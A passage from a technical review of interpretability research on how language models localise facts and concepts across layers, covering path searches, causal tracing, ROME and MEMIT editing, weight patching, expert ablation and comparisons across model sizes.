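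They first looked for the earliest layer at which the model could stop processing the name. They took the states of the name's tokens after a chosen layer and copied them into all the later layers. This froze the name while the rest of the prompt passed through the model as usual. When they froze it too early, the model produced an irrelevant word such as "The". In their illustration, layer 9 is the earliest at which freezing gives "German".

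They then searched for layers that the name could skip on the way. For this they needed a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". The search has four steps:

1. Take the vectors for "Angela Merkel" before the first layer and feed them directly into a later layer. Give the skipped layers the states for Bill Gates, so that they can't pass on anything about Merkel.
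2. Find the longest jump that still gives "German". Jumping to layer 5 gives "English", but jumping to layer 4 works, so layer 4 becomes the first layer on the path.
3. Take the output of layer 4 and again find the longest jump that works. This leads to layer 8.
4. Continue until the path reaches layer 9, or an earlier state that gives "German" when frozen.

To find an alternative route, they repeated the search without requiring it to end by the earliest sufficient layer. The averages were:

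| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Earliest sufficient layer | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Length of the main path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The path length counts the vectors before the first layer as one step, and the layer numbers start at 0. The average main path in LLaMA therefore uses 4.9 of the first 5.6 layers, and the average one in Qwen uses about 7 of the first 9. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better than LLaMA, where two thirds of the main paths skip no layers.

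Any path that differs from the main one counts as an alternative, but most alternatives went much deeper. The search favours deep paths because it always takes the longest jump available. As a check, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search, giving the skipped layers Merkel's most recent state instead of the data about Gates. Path lengths hardly changed, but the alternative paths now ended at layer 17.7 in LLaMA and 20.9 in Qwen. The number of layers on a path is therefore a more reliable result than the depth of the alternative.

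For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the early part of the main path to the later part of the alternative also gave the right answer, so the model must have at least three routes for those prompts.

### Is the final state enough?

Freezing the name at layer 9 leaves the states from earlier layers in place, and later tokens can read from those too. Hochman and colleagues therefore tested whether the last state on a path gives the answer without them. The table shows how often the model still answered correctly:

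| Where they put the final state | LLaMA, main | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, main | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All later layers, with data about the other entity in every earlier layer | 56% | 23% | 44% | 23% |
| All later layers and the layers on the path, with the other entity's data in the skipped layers | 66% | 52% | 47% | 35% |
| Every layer | 63% | 38% | 37% | 21% |

They conclude that the final state is often insufficient, and that the states along the path work together. The first row alone would not establish this, because the earlier layers supply the wrong person's data, and the model could fail because of that conflict. But the last row contains no data about another person, and LLaMA still failed on 37% of main paths, so conflict can't explain those failures. Later tokens may need the earlier states in their original form, or a late state may disrupt the early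 layers.

In a fourth test, they built the final state normally and then replaced it with the other entity's state in all the layers above. The model stopped giving the right answer in at least 94% of cases. The other tokens had evidently not yet received all the necessary information about Merkel when her state first became sufficient.

They also separated two effects that a layer on the path can have. It can change the name's own state, or it can pass information from that state to later tokens through attention. In half of LLaMA's main paths and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass information to later tokens. These paths were longer, averaging 7.4 steps in LLaMA, compared with 4.4 for the others. They therefore depend partly on information moving to other tokens, even though they are defined at the name's tokens.

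### Several layers, most of them early

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store each fact across several layers, because usually no single layer was enough and most facts had more than one route. But the main route is also quite localised in depth, ending after about 18% of LLaMA's layers and 25% of Qwen's. The alternative routes show that processing the name can also succeed deeper in the model, but there is still a difference between a short early route and a longer later one.

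Even if several layers must process the name, it is harder to justify concluding that several layers store the fact. When the experimenters freeze Merkel's name, the final word "is" still passes through every layer, where the model could retrieve "German" from a state that only identifies her. Some layers on the path may only assemble the name from its tokens. Busigin and Pinter found that models with rotary encoding, which LLaMA and Qwen both use, mostly assemble split words within one to five layers, which is close to the length of LLaMA's main path.

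Hochman and colleagues tried to recover the full name from the states along the path, but succeeded for only 13% of main paths in LLaMA and 9% in Qwen. They infer that the model often recalls the fact without first forming an explicit identity. However, the method might be bad at reading states from such early layers. They also found that different relations, such as a continent or a company's headquarters, used somewhat different layers, but these relations apply to different kinds of names, which might explain the difference. Comparing several facts about the same person would be a better test. If Merkel's mother tongue and birthplace had the same path, the path would probably be processing her name rather than storing either fact.

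A layer on the path is called necessary here because it is needed while the skipped layers carry data about Bill Gates. In an ordinary run, another route might make it unnecessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model with redundant parts, where any one part can be sufficient although none is necessary.

The search does not guarantee the shortest path either, because it is greedy and takes the best next step without looking further ahead. Suppose the name can jump to layer 3 or 4, and that layer 3's output can jump directly to layer 9, while layer 4's must pass through every layer from 5 to 9. The greedy search chooses layer 4 and finds a path of six layers instead of two. Hochman and colleagues say the search probably misses many routes, so they regard their count as a lower bound on redundancy. They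 do not know whether models use the deeper routes in ordinary runs or whether these are left over from training. They suggest that the need for several layers could help explain why the best layer to edit is often not the one that tracing identifies.

A less restrictive search finds even more shortcuts, but gives more reason to doubt that they reflect what the model does in an ordinary run. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) used a tree search over sequences of layers, allowing the model to skip or repeat them. The search found a shorter sequence that gave the right answer for 71.9% of the inputs that the model already answered correctly, and for 34.0% of those it originally got wrong. A search that checks its results against the right answer can therefore find routes that the model does not normally take. The same concern applies to Hochman and colleagues' alternative paths, although the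 model could answer all of their prompts unaided.

### Necessary and sufficient tokens

Redundancy can exist across tokens as well as layers. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested whether models gather information at punctuation marks. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on short reasoning problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", with the answers true, false and unknown. The task tests reasoning from rules stated in the prompt, so its results are only indirect evidence about definitions.

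At each layer, researchers set the states of the full stops and question mark to zero to test whether the punctuation was necessary. They then kept only those states and set all the others to zero to test whether it was sufficient. In GPT-2, it was both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers. In DeepSeek, which has 24 layers, it was sufficient in the first and last but necessary only in the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but not necessary in any of them. If a set of tokens is sufficient but not necessary, that suggests other tokens hold the same information.

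In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was enough, but the prompts seem to end with that question mark. If the model produces its answer there, the result mostly repeats Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's finding that late layers can do without the earlier tokens. The early-layer result is more informative. Full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4, which fits the idea that full stops collect part of each sentence's content for later use.

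In layer 4 of GPT-2, making more information available can also make the model less accurate. Accuracy was high when the question mark was the only token left, but low when every token except the full stops was present. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark's influence. Accuracy fell as they restored one in fifteen, one in five, one in two and then four in five of the other tokens. A small set of parts that is sufficient by itself can therefore stop being sufficient when other parts are added.

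Chauhan and colleagues also swapped the models' internal states for parts of rules between prompts. In rules of the form "if A, then B", swapping B's state affected GPT-2's answer mainly in the first five layers. In rules of the form "all A are B", the models gave the answer that fitted the new B in at least about 40% of cases at every layer. Chauhan and colleagues infer that the models repeatedly process such rules throughout their layers. But swapping the state of an earlier token after the final layer can't affect the answer, because no attention steps remain to carry the change there. A rate of 40% at that point must therefore be how often the models give the expected answer even without the swap, so a rate that stays at that level across layers is not evidence of distributed processing.

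## Editing a concept in the weights

Patching activations or skipping layers affects only a single run, whereas editing the weights has a lasting effect. If a model stores the link between "the boundary of a surface" and "edge" in one sublayer, changing the weights there should change the link with little effect on anything else, but if twenty sublayers share the link, changing one of them should achieve little. Researchers have therefore often treated a successful intervention as confirmation that they had found the right place, as Dai and colleagues did with their knowledge neurons.

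### A rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues based an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on their causal tracing results. ROME changes one matrix, *W*, which turns the expanded list of numbers inside an MLP sublayer into the sublayer's output. It treats *W* as a memory that links keys to values. The key *k*, which identifies the subject, is the expanded list at the subject's last token. The value *v* = *Wk* contains what the model associates with that subject.

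*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* gives the example of changing Lionel Messi's team from FC Barcelona to Inter Miami. The edit has three steps:

1. Run the model on "Lionel Messi plays for" and record *k* at the last token of the name.
2. Search for a value *v\** that makes the model answer "Inter Miami" when it replaces *v*.
3. Change *W* so that the same key now produces *v\**.

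The third step has an exact formula:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk) uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives Wk + (v\* − Wk), which is *v\**. For any other key *q*, the output shifts by the same vector, scaled by uᵀq / uᵀk. The change is called "rank-one" because it can only add multiples of a single vector to the matrix's output.

The matrix *C*, which researchers estimate from ordinary text, describes which entries of the keys tend to be large. Suppose keys have only two entries, which vary independently around zero with average squares of 9 and 1, and the edit is for *k* = (1, 1). Then *u* is (1/9, 1), so the key (1, 0) gets 10% of the shift and the key (0, 1) gets 90%. Without *C*, each would get half. The edit therefore depends mostly on the entry that is usually smaller in other text, which limits side effects.

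In GPT-J, *W* has about 67 million weights, and a rank-one edit usually changes nearly all of them slightly, although the edit is confined to one layer and one pattern of input. A later method, MEMIT, divides the change among several neighbouring layers and can insert many facts at once.

### Three tests of an edit

An edit should work on the original prompt, carry over to other wordings and leave other answers alone. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, turn each requirement into a score with a maximum of 1. The first two scores use the same formula, applied first to the original prompt and then to paraphrases:

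score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

Here *P* is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 2% to 51% scores 0.5.

For the third score, they use similar subjects that share the old answer. If an edit moves Paris out of France, Marseille should stay there:

score = 1 − |P(after) − P(before)| / (largest possible change)

If the edit raises the probability of the new answer for Marseille from 10% to 28%, the increase is 18 of a possible 90 percentage points, and the edit scores 1 − 18/90 = 0.8.

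### Tracing scores and edit success

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had used averages over many facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, edited each with ROME at nine layers, and recorded the first score. For the same facts and layers, they ran causal tracing on the MLP outputs, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time.

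If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, and edits work best there, a fact with a strong tracing effect at some layer should be easier to edit at that layer. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. They also calculated how much of the variation in edit success each kind of information could explain:

| Information used | Variation explained |
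|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Knowing the tracing effect as well as the layer added 0.1 percentage points. ROME and MEMIT normally edit layers 4 to 9, and edits there still worked for many facts whose tracing effect was strongest in other layers.

The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the rest, so there is little left for tracing to explain. But the result also held in experiments where tracing could have explained more. Hase and colleagues tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and added new tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never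 added more than 3.2 percentage points.

One task imitated tracing as closely as possible by requiring the editor to make the model give the right answer even with noise added to the subject. Tracing helped most on this task, but still added only about 3 points. Editing five layers at once, to match the five restored layers, made no difference. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. All the tests used short English statements of fact, so they do not directly cover definitions.

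### What a successful edit proves

An edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle" when the prompt mentions the Space Needle, and an editor changes layer 15 so that it adds 10 to the logit of "Paris" for the same subject. The model now answers "Paris", even though layer 5 still adds its 4 and layer 15 contributed nothing before the edit. Because the search for *v\** accepts any value that produces the new answer, a successful edit mainly shows that later layers respond to the value the editor wrote.

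Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. They find this surprising because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

The success of a smaller edit does not show where a concept is stored either. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tests this with truthfulness, editing activations rather than weights. The researchers picked 24 attention heads at random and searched for the best intervention on each one alone. Five of these interventions worked as well as the study's larger edits to 16 heads, though probes did not score highly on any of the five heads. If several heads can each control truthfulness, controlling it through one of them is no evidence that it is stored there. The choice of head still mattered, since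 most of the 24 did not do as well.

Defenders of tracing can reply that it was never meant to find the best place to edit. Hase and colleagues largely agree. In their view, tracing measures where activations carry a fact, while editing measures where changing the weights has the most effect, so a mismatch refutes neither. But if this reply is right, a successful edit no longer confirms a trace. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

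ROME's success also does little to single out any one layer, since nearly every layer tested in GPT-J would do.

### When the averages agree

The layers where traces peak can match the best layers for editing on average, even if they differ for individual facts. Suppose every fact is easiest to edit at layer 6, while the traces peak at layers scattered around 6. The average curves for tracing and editing would have similar shapes, but tracing a particular fact would not help an editor choose a layer.

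*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares averages of this kind. Masked diffusion models start with blanks in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps, and each token can draw on the whole text. The researchers edited each block of four neighbouring layers in turn and ranked the blocks by success. In the model LLaDA, this ranking correlated at 0.98 with the ranking by tracing effect. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. Unreliable tracing probably does not explain the low correlation, since two other ways of locating facts each correlated at 0.98 with tracing in Dream.

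The best token to edit can also differ from the one with the strongest tracing effect. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller model of the same type, tracing effects were strongest at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last token and 62% at the first.

The same experiments show that a failed edit is ambiguous too, because an edit can fail due to how the new value was chosen, even if the layer is suitable. Edits to LLaDA worked 92% of the time when the new answer was one token long, but only 27% of the time when it was four. In LLaMA-3-8B, which writes one token after another, success fell only from 98% to 89%. The researchers traced the problem to the search for the new value, *v\**, which had used only blank answers, although LLaDA also has to process partly filled ones as it writes. Including partly filled answers in the search raised success from 27% to 73%, with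 the same layers edited.

### Changing a definition

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, edited definitions instead of facts. Their dataset has 452 concepts from DBpedia, a public database, and 8,767 instances of those concepts. Most of the definitions come from Wikidata. "Publisher", for example, is defined as a "company that prints and distributes pressed goods or electronic media", and Victoria University Press is one of its instances. An edit replaces a concept's definition with that of another concept, so that a publisher might become a "very tall building".

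They compared four methods on four models. Three change the weights: ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning a single layer. The fourth only states the new definition in the prompt. Besides the usual tests, they asked whether each instance still belonged to the concept. If a publisher is now a very tall building, Victoria University Press should no longer count as one. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat when the new definition came from the same broad category as the old one:

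| | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the new definition predicted correctly | 100% | 92% | 91% | 89% |
| The same, with the question reworded | 90% | 71% | 78% | 87% |
| Unrelated definitions unchanged | 85% | 93% | 90% | 77% |
| Model's own text closer to the new definition | 81% | 45% | 58% | 67% |
| Instances no longer in the concept | 0.7% | 33% | 31% | 4% |

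The first row overstates success because the model predicted each token with the correct earlier tokens already in place. When the model wrote the definition by itself, an early mistake could change the rest of it. One edit scored 100% on the first test, but the model's own definition described the period when people play organised baseball instead of the hours when the sun is visible.

Changing a concept's definition mostly failed to change how the models classified its instances. The highest success rate for any model was 36%, and fine-tuning Mistral-7B changed none of its classifications. Fine-tuning was best at changing the definition LLaMA-2 wrote but had almost no effect on how it classified instances. If the model used one stored definition for both tasks, its answers to both should have changed together. This suggests that defining a concept and classifying its instances depend on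 at least partly different weights, or that the model uses the same weights differently for the two tasks.

But the instance test has weaknesses. Stating the new definition in the prompt changed only 4% of the instances, so part of the failure may come from the question rather than from where the model stores anything. The name "Victoria University Press" suggests a publisher regardless of the definition. The question also included two worked examples that stayed the same after the edit, one of which classified a real publishing house as a publisher. These would have encouraged the model to use category names in their ordinary senses.

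The higher figures for ROME and MEMIT are also hard to interpret. An edit that only damaged the model's handling of the word "publisher" could make it reject publishers without making it accept tall buildings. Testing whether the edited model counts skyscrapers as publishers would distinguish damage from a real change of meaning.

Wang, Mao and colleagues also traced "publisher" in LLaMA-2. With a prompt for the concept's definition, both attention and MLP outputs mattered in the early layers. With a prompt for the category of an instance, MLPs dominated in the early layers and attention in the late ones. They suggest this difference could explain why edits affect the definition but not the instances. Since tracing predicts edit success poorly for facts, this explanation needs a direct test.

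### Rules with several forms

A rule in mathematics or physics is suitable for such a test because you can write it as a formula, describe it in words or apply it to numbers. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited 200 rules in all three forms. For example, they changed the formula for the geometric mean of two numbers from √(a × b) to √(a + b), so that the answer for 16 and 9 changed from 12 to 5.

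They first traced the three forms separately:

| Model | Formulas and descriptions peak | Numerical instances peak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Layers 2–4 | Layers 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | Layers 3–5 | Layers 12–14 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Layers 7–9 | Layers 15–16 |

The later peak may reflect calculation rather than a second stored copy of the rule, since a model has to calculate as well as recall the rule to get 12 from 16 and 9.

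One version of MEMIT edits formulas and descriptions in the early layers and instances in the middle layers. Compared with the best rival method for each model, it raised the average score for applying the new rule to numbers by 13.9 percentage points, and the score for consistency across the three forms by 50.2 points.

Most of the second gain seems to come from editing all three forms rather than from the choice of layers. The rival methods edited only one form at a time. In Qwen2-7B, ordinary MEMIT scored 19.6% for consistency. Editing all three forms in one fixed block of layers raised this to 82.5%, and the full method reached 87.6%. The choice of layers mattered more for numerical problems, where making separate edits in the layers suggested by tracing, instead of in the fixed block, raised the score from 50.6% to 63.9%.

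This is better evidence that tracing can guide editing than most studies of facts provide, at least for numerical instances. However, the higher-scoring method also edited two groups of layers instead of one. Swapping the groups, so that instances went into the early layers and formulas into the middle ones, would test whether the edits need to match the traces or whether any two groups would work as well.

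### Copying weights from a trained model

ROME can succeed almost anywhere partly because it searches for a value that gives the desired answer. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this search by copying the weights of one attention head or neuron from a model trained to follow instructions into the version from before that training. They tested instructions such as writing entirely in capital letters, so their results concern behaviour rather than concepts.

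The effect is measured using a direction that represents the instruction at a middle-to-late layer. The trained version's hidden state has a higher cosine similarity to this direction than the untrained version's, and the score is how much of that gap the copied weights close, as a fraction.

For the capital-letters instruction, copying activations between the two versions of the model on the same input pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed mainly to neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour. Restoring those heads in the untrained version recovered little of it, while restoring the neurons recovered much more.

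Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons produce the signal and the heads gather and relay it. A similar division could explain why tracing is a poor guide to editing, since a trace can single out parts that only relay a signal.

The early neurons are a small part of the model but still numerous. One experiment restored 2,000 of them at a time, just under 1% of the MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, and no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. The ranking of neurons relied largely on a fast approximation to exact patching, and the two methods agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in that model.

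Weight patching can find only what training changed between the two versions. If the untrained version already represents capital letters, the method does not identify the weights responsible, even if they are essential. To apply the method to definitions, researchers would need two versions that differ in a known set of concepts, such as a model before and after it learns some invented words.

### Switching off experts

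In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP sublayer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. This gives researchers a unit of weights larger than a neuron but smaller than a layer. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) used two such models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each has about 6,000 experts, 128 per layer, and selects eight per layer for each token.

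They asked the same factual questions in 12 to 42 languages and looked for experts that the router favoured when the model answered correctly. They then switched off these experts, about 20 per question, without changing any weights. The table shows how often a right answer became wrong:

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
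| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number chosen at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The experts are therefore fairly specific to a question, but they are still large. Experts hold about 95% of GLM-4.5-Air's 106 billion parameters, so 20 of them contain roughly 350 million weights, about five times as many as the matrix that ROME edits in GPT-J.

The experts for a question were also spread across layers, quite evenly in Qwen3 and with only slightly more in the late-middle layers of GLM. Bandarkar and colleagues excluded the first and last few layers from the search, along with experts that were prominent in many questions.

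Switching off the chosen experts left at least half of the right answers intact, which the researchers attribute partly to redundant routes. It had less effect when a model had answered correctly in more than 80% of the languages. The method cannot be applied to facts that a model knows in every language, so it may make knowledge look more localised than it usually is. Making the router favour the chosen experts did not help the models answer correctly in more languages, so the experts were often necessary but apparently not sufficient. They may support another step in answering, such as recognising a name in the question, without storing the fact itself.

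## Results for models of different sizes

Most experiments on where models encode concepts use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to larger ones. A larger model could encode more concepts in separate components, making each concept more localised, or it could spread each concept across more layers and attention heads. Comparisons between model sizes don't consistently support either possibility.

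### What makes sizes hard to compare

Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters have 24, 28 and 36 layers. Researchers therefore tend to compare layers by relative depth, which is a layer's position as a percentage of the total number of layers. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this because a deeper model can spread the same stage of processing over more layers.

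But relative depth can also create a trend. If a 24-layer model and a 36-layer model both finish recognising a word at layer 8, the relative depths are 33% and 22%. The larger model then appears to finish earlier, although both used the same number of layers.

Aljaafari and colleagues list 32 layers for Gemma-2B, while Jin and colleagues list 18. If the model has 18 and Aljaafari and colleagues placed their merges based on 32, their merge at "25% depth" would have been at layer 8, nearly halfway up the model.

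Models from different families also differ in their tokenisers and training data. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) examines how context shifts a model's vectors for concepts. The similarity of these shifts between models correlated more closely with the models' competence than with their parameter count, although the study could not separate competence from the quality of the training data. Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences in tokenisers and training data, but larger models are still usually more competent.

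Models of different sizes can also be tested on different items, because experimenters often keep only the items that a model answers correctly before the intervention. A larger model answers more items correctly, and the additional items probably include rarer words and less certain answers, which any disturbance is more likely to change.

### Are larger models more fragile?

Aljaafari and colleagues merged the tokens of each word into one vector and concluded that larger models are more fragile. They cite Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lost 10.0 percentage points of accuracy on definitions at 25% depth, and Qwen2.5-3B, which lost 13.6. But they note that Llama3-3B was more vulnerable than Llama3-8B. The table shows the losses for each family with more than one size. The first column of results gives the average loss over all four ways of merging, and the other columns give the losses when tokens were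 merged by averaging their vectors.

| Model | Definitions, 25% depth, all four ways | Definitions, 25% depth | Synonyms, 75% depth | Hypernyms, 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 8.1 | 2.7 | 94.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 8.8 | 4.9 | 27.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.2 | 4.2 | 66.3 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 4.5 | 22.2 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.6 | 8.6 | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| Llama3-3B | 35.7 | 8.1 | 39.3 | 24.5 |
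| Llama3-8B | 31.6 | 5.9 | 50.6 | 24.4 |

On the definitions task, losses grow with model size in Qwen and shrink in Llama. In GPT-2 they grow only slightly, even though the large model has three times as many layers as the small one. The Qwen trend persists after fine-tuning, with average losses of 5.2, 6.7 and 8.2 points from the smallest model to the largest. On the other two tasks, GPT-2 large is much more robust than GPT-2 small, and the mid-sized Qwen model is far more robust than the other two.

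The effect of merging whole phrases also changes with model size in opposite directions in GPT-2 and Qwen. When the experimenters averaged each phrase of a definition at 75% depth, the loss fell from 78.7 points in GPT-2 small to 42.1 in GPT-2 large. In Qwen, it rose from 58.0 to 64.6 to 74.7 points as model size increased.

The claim looks stronger when the Llama models are compared with GPT-2 small, but those models also differ in tokeniser and training data. Size can't explain the difference between Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Gemma-2B is the smaller model, yet it lost an average of 52.6 points on definitions at 25% depth across the four ways of merging.

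Even the Qwen trend may come from the choice of items. Before merging, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered about 1,230 definitions correctly and Qwen2.5-3B about 1,990. If the larger model's items include all of the smaller one's, and merging does the same damage to these in both models, then overturning 24% of the larger model's additional answers would account for its full loss of 13.6 points. That rate is plausible for words the model can only just identify. Scoring both models on the definitions that both answer correctly would test this explanation.

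Even if the larger Qwen model is more fragile, its concepts aren't necessarily more distributed. A depth of 25% is layer 6 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and layer 9 in Qwen2.5-3B, so the larger model had three more layers in which to assemble its words. It may assemble them more slowly, or blended vectors may disrupt it more. The merging experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

### The depth at which concepts become readable

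Jin and colleagues compared their probe results across model sizes within each family. They report that larger models reach a higher peak accuracy. On tasks where accuracy rises substantially from layer to layer, it also levels off at an earlier relative depth in larger models. On tasks where accuracy changes little, it levels off early at every size. They found two exceptions in the Qwen family. Accuracy on the coin-flip puzzles levelled off later in larger models, and the depth at which accuracy on film reviews levelled off went up and down as size increased. They saw similar exceptions in Gemma.

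Statements about the locations of cities illustrate the general trend. A quarter of the way through the layers, probes scored 93% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 98.5% in the 13-billion-parameter one. The smaller model has 32 layers and the larger one 40, so this compares layer 8 with layer 10. The larger model's concepts became readable at an earlier percentage of its depth, but not necessarily after fewer layers. On the coin-flip puzzles, probes at the halfway point scored lower in the larger model, at 82.5% against 91.5%.

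Two of the Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters, both have 24 layers, which removes this problem. On the statements about cities, the larger model was less accurate a quarter of the way through its layers (58% against 73%) but more accurate halfway through (97.5% against 93.5%). On most other tasks, it was slightly more accurate at both depths. The evidence that the larger model is more accurate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reaches understanding at an earlier layer. Wider hidden states also give a linear probe more numbers to work with, so part of the improvement may come from the probe.

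In two other comparisons, covering several model sizes, the match was closest in the middle layers. *Beyond Language* (2026) measured how well the similarities between a model's hidden states match the similarities between concepts, across formats such as ordinary language and mathematics. The match was best in the middle layers of all five models. The highest correlation rose with scale, from 0.100 to 0.200, which is still weak. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) matched the sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B by the correlation between their activations. The two models were most alike in their middle layers and much less alike in the early and late ones.

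These results suggest that larger models do not encode concepts in a completely different part of the network than smaller models do. They don't show how many layers any one concept depends on, because a set of concepts can be most readable in the middle layers whether each concept depends on two layers or ten.

### More neurons, smaller effects

Gurnee and colleagues studied models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from one family, and found no single trend in the number of neurons a feature needs. Their results for French neurons show how much comparisons between sizes depend on the measure used. Zeroing one French neuron had an effect 40 times as large in the smallest model as in the largest. But the largest model has about 43 times as many MLP neurons, so the effect shrank roughly in line with one neuron's share of the total.

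French seems more distributed in the larger model when its spread is counted in neurons, because a single neuron matters less there, but its spread may have hardly changed as a proportion of the model. The match between the two ratios could be a coincidence, since it involves only one neuron from each model. Even so, researchers comparing models of different sizes should state whether the budget is a number of parts or a percentage of them.

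The same ambiguity affects a result from *Beyond Language*. In each of its five models, 20–23% of middle-layer neurons responded to content regardless of format. If the percentage is constant, a model with more middle-layer neurons also has a larger number that respond this way.

A neuron's function may also change with model size. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tested four very small models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters, on the roles that words play in a sentence. Disabling neurons associated with time hurt performance at every size, but disabling those associated with the agent, the one who performs an action, hurt the smaller models and improved the larger ones. Roles are not concepts in the dictionary sense, and even the largest of these models is smaller than GPT-2 small. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a set of neurons found in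 a small model will have a counterpart with the same function in a large one.

### Narrow and broad concepts in two Gemma models

In the concept swaps by Almeida and colleagues, only the two Gemma-2 models allow a comparison of sizes within one generation of a model family. The share of pairs in which the narrower concept came first was lower in the 9B model than in the 2B model for animals (67% against 74%) and food (73% against 76%), but higher for trees (89% against 76%). The difference for food is a single pair of concepts (36 out of 49 against 37). The difference for trees is six pairs out of 45, and one broader concept with an unusual depth could account for most of it.

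The two models also seem to have been tested on different sets of animal pairs, since the exact percentages correspond to 97 of 131 pairs in the smaller model and 95 of 142 in the larger one. These figures therefore show no single trend with size. Even a clear trend would describe only the order of concepts, not their spread.

### Planning a rhyme

Two wider series of patching experiments include models with up to 70 billion parameters, though neither tests definitions or categories. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested how models prepare a rhyme. They gave each model the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and let it write the second. They then replaced the hidden state at "fright" with the state at "fear" from an otherwise identical prompt. The patch succeeded if the new second line rhymed with "fear", for example by ending in "appear".

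They used five pairs of prompts and drew 20 completions for each. The table shows how often the patch succeeded when they replaced the states at all layers:

| Family | At the last word of the first line | At the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 1%, 1.7B: 15%, 4B: 42%, 8B: 53%, 14B: 63%, 32B: 76% | At most 7% |
| Gemma-3 | 1B: 37%, 4B: 78%, 12B: 90%, 27B: 85% | 27B: 67%, others at most 1% |
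| Llama-3 | 1B: 59%, 3B: 87%, 8B: 79%, 70B: 75% | At most 2% |

Ma and Rui consider patching the last word effective in Qwen3 only at 4 billion parameters and above, but it worked in Gemma-3 and Llama-3 at 1 billion, so the threshold is not general. The measure also requires the model to produce a rhyme, so a small Qwen model that rhymes badly would score low even if its state at "fear" contained all the information needed to rhyme.

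In all three families, probes found information about the coming rhyme in the largest model's state at the line break. In Gemma-3, the probe's advantage over one trained at the next position grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. Yet patching the line break changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. Researchers using only probes would have concluded that large models generally move their plan to the line break.

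In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, single-layer patches at the last word lost most of their effect around layer 30. Patches at the line break began to work at about the same depth and succeeded 63% of the time at layer 33. Ma and Rui found no such shift in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, so size alone does not produce it. They describe patches at the last word as effective at every layer of those two models, but this can't be true of the final layer, since no attention step follows it.

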